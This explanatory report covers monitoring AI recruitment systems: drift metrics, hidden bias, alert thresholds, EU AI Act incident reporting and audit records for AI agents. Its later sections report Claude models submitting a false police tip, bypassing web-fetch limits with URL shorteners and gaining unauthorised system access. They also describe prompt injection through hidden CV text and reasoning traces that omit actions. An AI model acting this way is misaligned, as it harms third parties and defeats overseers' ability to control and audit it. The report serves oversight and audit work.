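| 40 to 59 | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 to 100 | 20% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |

The total is about 0.063. As a rule of thumb, analysts treat a PSI below 0.1 as little change, 0.1 to 0.25 as worth investigating, and anything higher as a major shift. In this case the result is misleading, because the cut-off for an invitation is 60 and the system now recommends inviting 30% of applicants instead of 20%, or 3,000 a year instead of 2,000. The formula doesn't take the cut-off into account, so the employer should also track the share of applicants the system recommends inviting.

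The threshold also does not depend on the number of applications. With 833 in a month, chance alone would almost never produce a shift as large as the one in the table, yet the PSI stays below 0.1. If the employer used ten equal bands and calculated the PSI daily from 40 applications, it would average more than 0.2 even if nothing had changed, and it could not be calculated on days when a band was empty. At this volume, a monthly figure with a few bands makes more sense.

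Gradual changes can also go unnoticed if the employer always compares each month with the previous one. If the top band grows by one percentage point a month, each PSI will be about 0.001 or less, and the band will grow from 20% to 30% in ten months without an alert. A fixed reference period avoids this, although the employer has to replace it after a deliberate change such as a new cut-off.

The PSI doesn't show why scores changed. The model may have changed, or applicants may have started using chatbots to match their CVs to the job description. To separate these causes, the provider can rescore the same set of old CVs every month. If the scores of those CVs stay the same, the change probably came from the applicants rather than the system.

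### What a stable average can hide

In the April example, the three bands for applicants with foreign job titles shift from 50/30/20% to 60/30/10%. These applicants are a tenth of all applicants, so the overall figures move only to 51/30/19%, and the PSI is 0.0007. If the employer calculated the PSI for this group alone, it would be 0.088. That is still below 0.1, even though the system recommends inviting half as many of these applicants as before.

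Overall accuracy is hardly more informative. If every lost recommendation was a mistake, the error rate might rise from 5% to 15% in this group but only from 5% to 6% among all applicants.

*TRACE* (Pathak, 2026) describes a system that checks 50,000 financial transactions a day for fraud, with 98.46% accuracy. By the paper's own measure, 23% of all decisions lacked an adequate explanation, but 62% did in the category with the highest regulatory risk. This is one author's account of one system, and it concerns the quality of explanations, but any overall average can hide a much worse result in one category.

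The employer can find foreign job titles in its records, but it usually has no data on ethnic origin. Article 4a, which the European Union added to the AI Act in July 2026, allows deployers of high-risk systems to process such sensitive data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The employer must also pseudonymise the data, restrict access to it and delete it after correcting the bias. It must not pass the data to others, so it would have to run the comparison itself and send the provider only the results.

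Article 4a does not require employers to check for bias. An employer that never checks will have no figures showing discrimination, so a cautious legal department has a reason to avoid checking.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

To measure accuracy, the employer needs to know which recommendations were right. It might find this out for the people it hires after a six-month probation period, so it would discover a fault that occurred in April no earlier than autumn. Rejected applicants never have a performance record, so if the system starts rejecting good ones, the performance of those hired may not change.

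Other fields have the same difficulty. Rao and colleagues cite research by Dolin and others, which found that the correct answers needed to check a deployed system's outputs are often delayed, costly or unavailable. Changes in scores are therefore an imperfect substitute for measuring accuracy, because scores can shift without a loss of accuracy, and vice versa.

Blind reassessment of a random sample can supply the missing answers. It works as a yearly test but is slow as a regular alarm. Suppose recruiters reassess 100 applications each quarter, and the employer investigates if they find ten or more wrong recommendations. With a true error rate of 5%, chance alone would trigger an investigation in about 3% of quarters. If the error rate doubled to 10%, the employer would investigate in only 55% of quarters.

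Using both methods makes sense because score and recommendation figures take little effort to collect and can be checked weekly, while blind reassessment can establish whether a change did harm.

### How many false alarms to expect

Suppose the employer checks 20 measures every week, and each has a 1% chance of triggering an alert when nothing is wrong. The employer should expect 10.4 false alarms a year (20 × 52 × 0.01). If the measures are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in any given week is about 18% (1 − 0.99^20). If they tend to move together, the yearly average is the same but the false alarms come in clusters.

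Ten false alarms a year, at half a day each, would take about five working days, which most employers could manage. But if the employer calculated every measure separately for ten groups of applicants to avoid misleading averages, it would have 200 measures and two false alarms a week. Staff would soon dismiss alerts without checking them, much as recruiters may confirm scores without reading the CV.

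A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real faults. The April example, treating the 20% reference share as exact, shows the trade-off.

| Alert if the monthly count is | Chance of a false alarm each month | Chance of catching the fall to 10% in the first month |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or lower | 0.9% | 55% |
| 11 or lower | 7.6% | 88% |

Another option is to require the same measure to cross its threshold two weeks in a row. This would cut the 10.4 false alarms to about one every ten years if the weeks are independent, but it would delay every real alert by a week and miss faults that last only a few days. For faults that can harm many applicants quickly, such as rejection emails going out before anyone has reviewed them, the employer should act on the first alert.

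No threshold is right for every measure, so the employer should record why it chose each threshold, how many alerts the threshold triggered and how many of those were real. Thirty false alerts in a row are a good reason to change a threshold, but an auditor should ask why the employer raised one the week after an inconvenient alert.

### What NIST learned from practitioners

The NIST framework calls for monitoring in production but prescribes no measures or thresholds. NIST AI 800-4, a report by Rao and colleagues published in March 2026, documents what makes monitoring difficult. It draws on three online workshops held in April and May 2025: one for federal agencies, one for outside experts and a larger one for members of NIST's AI consortium. Rao and colleagues also reviewed the literature, expanding an initial set of 23 papers to 87. Two reviewers sorted statements from the workshops and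 papers into six categories of monitoring.

| Category | What it measures | Example in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Scores and error rates after an update |
| Operational | Whether the service and its infrastructure are reliable | Applications that never received a score |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Overrides and planted errors caught |
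| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | Hidden instructions in CVs |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and policies | Rejections without a second review |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people | The same applicants rejected by many employers |

Practitioners described fragmented logging in operational monitoring, with records scattered across separate systems and hard to combine. In the running case, an employer that wants the override rate for each model version needs scores from the provider and decisions from its own applicant database. If the two don't share application numbers, the employer can't calculate the rate, even if each log is complete.

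Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the statements in the literature, which Rao and colleagues take as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the subject. Practitioners wanted to know how people change their behaviour as they use a system, and thought that organisations did too little with the usage data they already collect. One participant expected users to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. For an employer, this suggests that a "report a strange score" button is useful but can't replace planted errors.

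The most general complaint was that methods were missing. Participants said there were no standards to monitor against and that it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". They also lacked agreed baselines, thresholds for action and reliable data for checking outputs. Several mentioned cost. The report's open questions include how often to monitor and how monitoring relates to auditing.

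The report collects opinions and does not test any method or measure how common each problem is. The workshops took place in spring 2025 and the literature search ended that June, so it may miss newer tools. It also concentrates on generative AI, so some of the gaps it identifies are less serious for a recruitment system with a numerical score, for which the PSI and similar measures already exist. In its summary, *New Report*, NIST asks for comments while it considers how best to support organisations with monitoring.

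### The provider's monitoring plan

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX* defines a post-market monitoring system as all the provider's activities to collect and review experience from the use of its system, in order to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. The provider must actively collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime to evaluate whether it still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, such as a chatbot that helps applicants write their CVs.

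The monitoring has to follow a written plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. The Commission was due to issue a binding template for the plan by February 2026. The July amendment replaced the binding template with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for recruitment systems start. According to the amendment's preamble, this gives providers more freedom to fit the monitoring to their organisation. Without a binding template, different providers' plans may also be hard to compare.

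A provider can detect a faulty update much sooner than a single employer can. If 50 employers of the same size use the system, about 1,000 applicants with foreign job titles apply each week. A fall from 200 recommended invitations to 100 would be obvious within a week, while a single employer might miss the same proportional drop for a month or two. But the provider can't see whether recruiters corrected the mistakes unless employers share their decisions. Article 26 requires deployers to inform the provider where relevant, so the plan should specify which figures each employer sends and how often.

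### When a fault becomes a serious incident

Under Article 73, providers must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they occurred. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to certain kinds of harm (*Article 73*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The kind most relevant to hiring is a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, such as the ban on ethnic discrimination. Discrimination that shows up as a PSI above 0.1 could therefore be a serious incident, but the PSI value alone is not one.

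The provider must report as soon as it has established that the AI system caused the incident, or that there is a reasonable likelihood that it did. The Act also sets final deadlines, which run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident.

| Type of incident | Final deadline |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, roughly a breach that harms people in several EU countries | 2 days |
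| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents: serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

A provider generally has 15 days to report a serious hiring incident. If the same discriminatory update reached employers in several EU countries, an authority could treat it as a widespread infringement, and the provider would have only two days. The provider can send an incomplete report first and add the rest later.

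An employer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then the authority and any importer or distributor. If it can't reach the provider, it has to make the report itself.

Articles 72 and 73 have formally applied since 2 August 2026 but, like the right to an explanation, they probably have little effect on hiring before December 2027.

Under the amendment, providers that the AI Office supervises now report to that office, which passes the information to a national authority. As with Article 86, the penalty for breaching Article 73 normally depends on national law, but the AI Office can fine these providers up to EUR 15 million or 3% of turnover for breaches of any applicable provision.

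The European Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 and a reporting template in September 2025. The draft also covers how the article relates to reporting duties under other EU laws, according to Latham & Watkins. For example, if the April fault had also sent applicants' CVs to the wrong employer, the GDPR would normally require the employer to notify its data protection authority within 72 hours. According to EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the Commission planned to develop the guidance further during 2026. No final version seems to have appeared by early December.

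Separate rules apply to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) describes how OpenAI disclosed to the AI Office a July incident involving its models.

### What an incident report draws on

Whatever form the final template takes, an authority investigating the April update would probably ask these questions.

| Question | Records that could answer it |
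|---|---|
| Which version caused the problem? | Log entry for the update, version history, technical documentation |
| When did it start, and whom did it affect? | Log entries for each application, monthly figures |
| Why do you suspect the system? | March applications rescored with both versions |
| Did recruiters notice? | Review records, overrides, reports of strange scores |
| When did you become aware? | Alert, messages between the companies, investigation notes |
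| What have you done about it? | Instruction to ignore scores, record of the fix, list of reopened applications |

The date of awareness could easily lead to a dispute. Suppose the employer receives the alert on 2 May and the provider's tests confirm the fault on 9 May. Under the 15-day limit, the report is due by 17 May if the alert counts as awareness, or by 24 May if only the test result does. An employer that leaves the alert unread for two weeks could therefore use up nearly all the provider's time. The contract should require the employer to pass on alerts within a day. If the companies decide a fault is not a serious incident, they should record their reasons, because an authority may disagree later.

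Correcting the fault can also destroy evidence. Article 73 requires the provider to inform the authorities before altering the system during its investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The provider should save a complete copy of the faulty version and inform the authorities before restoring the old one. Meanwhile, the employer can tell recruiters to ignore the scores, which protects applicants without changing the software.

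The companies also have to keep the logs long enough. If they keep them for only the minimum six months, the entries from April could be gone by the end of October. If the employer first discovered the fault in a yearly test in November, it could report that the system had probably discriminated, but it might not be able to identify the people affected. Both companies should stop deleting logs as soon as an alert looks serious.

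The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority also informs the bodies that protect those rights. Article 73 does not require anyone to tell the rejected applicants, so they may learn of the fault only if the employer reopens their applications.

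## Records of what AI agents did and who authorised it

The screening system in the running case only scores each application, so one log entry can hold the score, the recruiter's decision and her reason. An AI agent carries out a task by choosing its own steps, such as searching a database, sending an email or passing work to another agent. If the employer adds a recruiting agent in June 2028 and a recruiter tells it to deal with the day's decisions, that one request could produce hundreds of log entries on computers belonging to several companies.

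### Why agents strain ordinary logs

An auditor can learn which steps an AI agent took only from a record made at the time. With ordinary software, an auditor can read the design and know roughly what happened each time the program ran. But an agent given the same task twice may take different steps, and a task can involve anything from a handful of steps to thousands (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, 2026).

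Harm can also come from a combination of steps that are each acceptable. The recruiting agent is allowed to read interview notes and email applicants, but it should not email one applicant the notes about another. A reviewer who checks each log entry separately against the agent's permissions would not catch this.

Agents also separate roles that used to belong to one person. In an ordinary applicant database, the recruiter who decides to reject an applicant also logs in and records the rejection. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, explain that with an agent, these roles may be split among the person who asked, the agent that chose the action, the software that holds the login credentials and the service that receives the request. The service's log may then show only that a request arrived with valid credentials.

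This creates what security researchers call the confused deputy problem, in which an intermediary uses its own authority for somebody who lacks it. For example, a trainee who is not allowed to reject applicants could ask the recruiting agent to do it, and the database would accept the agent's request.

Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on how agents get permission to act. They concluded that few documented deployments reliably let people trace every important action to a human, confirm that it stayed within what that person had delegated, and contest it afterwards.

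### Building the record

The employer needs five kinds of record to establish who authorised an agent's action.

| Record | What it should contain | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's identity | Name, version and the company that runs it | Which agent acted? |
| Permission | What the agent may do, who allowed it, from when and until when | Was it allowed to? |
| Delegation | The exact instruction and data passed on, and the limits attached | What did one agent ask another to do? |
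| Action and result | The tool used, the details sent to it and what came back | What actually happened? |
| Human approval | Who approved, when, and exactly what they saw | Did a person agree to this? |

The agent needs its own identity. If it uses a recruiter's login, the database will attribute the agent's decisions to her, including any it makes while she is on holiday.

A log entry marked "permitted" shows only that the software allowed the action, not that the agent had the authority to take it. Janssen argues that to show delegated authority was valid, a record must establish that somebody had granted it, nobody had revoked it, and it covered the action and was in force at the time. Suppose that at noon on 12 June the employer withdraws the agent's permission to send rejections, but the email software updates its list of permissions only overnight. The software would mark a rejection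 sent at 12:03 as permitted, although the agent no longer had the authority to send it.

In a well-designed system, an agent never delegates more authority than it has. The recruiting agent may have access to all applications, but an agent it asks to email one applicant needs only her address and the message. If the delegation record includes these limits, an auditor can check whether the second agent exceeded them.

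The result of an action needs its own field because an attempt can fail, for instance when an email never reaches the applicant.

An approval should cover one specific action. If the agent changes the recipient after a recruiter has approved an email, her approval no longer applies. The employer can detect the change by storing a hash of the approved message and recipient with the approval, then comparing it with a hash of what the agent sent.

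An agent's action could be improper even if all five records were in order, because the agent could have taken its instructions from the wrong source. For example, an applicant could hide text in his CV telling the agent to invite him, a trick known as prompt injection. Surapani and colleagues therefore distinguish a record of who passed authority to whom from a record of where content came from and where it went. The second record would show that the instruction to invite the applicant came from his own CV.

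The employer then has to connect these records in a trace, a linked record of every step in one task. Under Trace Context, a World Wide Web Consortium standard, each request carries two identifiers, one for the whole task and one for the step that made the request. A company that receives the request can attach the same task identifier to its own log entries. But the standard also lets the company start a new trace, with a new identifier, when the request enters its systems. In that case, the employer's contract should require the company to record which new identifier replaced which old one, and to supply the log entries when asked.

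### The wrong Maria Costa

Suppose two job applicants named Maria Costa are waiting for an answer on 14 June 2028. Recruiter R-22 rejects one (application A-21630) and plans to invite the other (application A-21655). The employer's recruiting agent asks a scheduling agent run by another company to contact the rejected applicant, but the scheduling agent sends the rejection to the other Maria Costa.

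| Time | Event | Who has the record | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | R-22 rejects an applicant | Employer | Staff code, decision, application A-21630 |
| 10:03 | The recruiting agent passes on the task | Both companies | "Task sent" and "task received" |
| 10:04 | The scheduling agent looks up an address | Scheduling company | The address for A-21655 |
| 10:05 | The scheduling agent sends the rejection | Scheduling company | The message and proof of delivery |

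The records don't include the content of the 10:03 instruction. If the recruiting agent sent the number A-21630, the scheduling agent looked up the wrong person. If it sent A-21655, the recruiting agent made the mistake. If it sent only the name, its instruction was ambiguous, and the scheduling agent guessed when it should have asked.

Without that content, the employer can blame the scheduling company, which can reply that its agent did what the employer's agent requested. Both logs might be complete and tamper-evident as far as they go, but neither company can be held to account for the error or knows which agent to repair. The employer still has to answer to the applicant but can't tell her what went wrong. R-22 does have evidence that she rejected the right person.

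The companies could prevent this dispute by each storing the full instruction. The scheduling company could also return a signed copy when the task arrives, so that neither side could later produce a different version.

Recording every message may still not preserve the links. If the recruiting agent summarises its task as "reject Maria Costa", the application number is lost before the instruction leaves the employer. According to Janssen, the things a record can't capture without extra instrumentation include summaries that lose their source and people copying information from one screen to another.

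### Approving actions or checking sequences

Having a person approve every action an agent takes is the simplest way to keep her in charge, but it can produce weak evidence of judgement. Suppose the agent takes 25 actions for each job application, or 1,000 on a day with 40 applications. At ten seconds per approval, a recruiter would spend 2 hours and 47 minutes that day approving actions, mostly trivial ones such as opening a file. The log would contain a named approval for every action, each based on only ten seconds of attention.

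The employer could instead require approval only for actions above a certain level of risk, such as contacting an applicant or changing the status of an application. With two such actions per application, the recruiter would review 80 a day and could spend two minutes on each and still finish in slightly less time. The employer should also record the risk ratings of the other 920 actions, because an auditor who sees only the approvals can't tell whether the agent rated something important as harmless.

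A threshold can miss many small actions that add up to a large one. For example, reading one applicant's file is routine, but an agent could read 5,000 and compile a list of applicants' health problems. Surapani and colleagues count limiting this accumulation among the main unresolved problems in agent security.

Kaptein and colleagues propose rules that apply to whole sequences of actions. Before each step, software outside the agent calculates the probability that the step would break a policy, based on which agent is acting, what it has done so far, its proposed next step and the current state of the organisation. For example, the employer could block any rejection email unless the same trace contains a recruiter's decision to reject the application with the same number.

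| Method | Evidence it leaves | Would it have stopped the rejection? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | One approval per action | Only if the screen showed the application number and the recruiter noticed the mismatch |
| Approval above a risk threshold | Risk ratings, and approvals for the riskier actions | The same, but the recruiter would have more time to notice |
| Rules on sequences | The rule, its version, the steps it checked and the result | Yes, if the rule compared the recipient's application with the recruiter's decision |

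Rules on sequences leave the most useful evidence, because an auditor can run the same rule over last month's traces and see whether it gives the same results. But a rule detects only the problems that someone anticipated when writing it. It also needs data from both companies to compare the recruiter's decision with the scheduling agent's choice of address. The proposal is conceptual and Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments, so it is uncertain how well it would work with thousands of steps.

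They would keep human approval, but they argue that it doesn't work for large volumes and that an agent may already have broken a rule before it reaches the approval screen. Their scheme uses a rule to determine when to ask a person and what to show her. The employer could, for example, let routine emails through and send a recruiter only the cases where two applicants share a name.

### Guidance from NIST and Singapore

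NIST is working on how organisations can identify agents and control what they may do. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from February, proposes a project to demonstrate this with commercially available technology. The project would cover telling agents apart from people, granting agents permissions, linking them to the users they act for, logging their actions and tracking the data they use.

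The paper considers existing standards before proposing new ones. One is OAuth, which gives software a token for limited access so that users don't have to share their passwords. Another is the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to outside tools. It uses OAuth for permissions. Surapani and colleagues cite a study that found 177,436 agent tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026, in public repositories for this protocol.

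The concept paper's discussion of evidence consists mostly of questions. Booth and colleagues ask how to make agents "log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner", and how to link an action to a human authorisation so that nobody can later deny it. The two companies in the Maria Costa case could not answer these questions.

The project would at first exclude agents from untrusted outside sources, such as one that applies for a job on an applicant's behalf. It also excludes systems that only retrieve documents and generate an answer. The employer's recruiting agent would therefore be in scope, but a screening system that only reads a CV and a skills guide and returns a score probably would not.

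The paper received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference talk on 10 November. The responses have shaped the planned project, but NIST has not yet produced the practice guide meant to result from it. NIST has also started a blog series on the subject. The second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), appeared in October.

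Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework is voluntary for organisations and has four parts: limiting risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, applying technical controls, and helping users to use agents responsibly.

The Singapore framework recommends checkpoints at which a person has to approve an agent's action, especially if the action is high-stakes or irreversible. This is closest to approval above a risk threshold. Sending a rejection email would be a sensible checkpoint because the employer can't unsend it. The framework also recommends linking each agent's identity to a responsible person or department. In the running case, that would identify who was responsible for each agent, but the companies would still need the text of the instruction to establish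 which agent made the mistake.

### When nobody reads the trace

A detailed record of an agent's actions is of little use until somebody examines it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes several cases in which Claude models did things they should not have done on real websites. In one, a model submitted a false tip about an unsolved killing to the Philadelphia police.

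According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), the company told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The model landed on a page with a police tip form and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the website contained no description.

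The model submitted the tip on 18 July. Neither the police nor Anthropic knew about it until Anthropic found it in its own test logs on 28 September, as reported in Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The evidence had existed for 72 days by then, and Anthropic made the case public 11 days later. The tip had gone to spam and the police did not investigate it, but they called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

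The case also shows the weakness of defining permissions by what an agent may not do. The employer would be safer listing what its recruiting agent may do, such as emailing applicants through one approved service, and blocking everything else.

In other cases, models used URL shorteners to get around limits in their web-fetching tool. A log of only the requested addresses would show the shortener and not the site the model reached, so the system should also log the final address.

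Anthropic said these cases had minimal real-world impact. It notified the government agencies involved and switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably detects such behaviour.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while preparing material for METR, the outside evaluator, it noticed a set of transcripts that the search had overlooked and then found the fourth case.

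The fourth incident happened in January, so the evidence was at least six months old when Anthropic found it. The AI Act's six-month minimum retention period for logs would not have applied to these tests, but a company that deleted its logs after six months could have lost the evidence before it knew to look for it.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. That is reassuring, but a company that uses a model to review the same family of models should also have people check a sample of the transcripts it cleared. The police tip became known 19 days after Anthropic published this result. The company considers it much less serious, but it shows that a search for break-ins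 may miss other things an agent shouldn't have done.

In October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published advice on such cases in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though they may also apply to deployers. They include testing the monitoring itself, keeping evidence, and informing affected parties, the government and the public.

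The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's rules or safeguards. "Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. To classify the Maria Costa email, or an invitation prompted by hidden text in a CV, the employer would therefore need records of everything the agent read as well as everything it did.

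### A model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a company can store this text with the trace. In the Maria Costa case, the scheduling agent might have written that it found two applicants with that name and chose the more recent one. That would explain the mistake much faster than a list of database queries.

A model's written reasoning can leave out what the model did, according to findings in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. OpenAI expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. Its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better base models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and that some kinds of training give models more control over what they write, though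 OpenAI regards these as imperfect measures.

The employer should therefore check the reasoning against a log kept by software outside the model. If the scheduling agent wrote that it had confirmed the application number, but the log contains no such lookup, the employer should assume the check never took place. If the reasoning and the log agree, the explanation is more credible, though it may leave out other factors that influenced what the model did.
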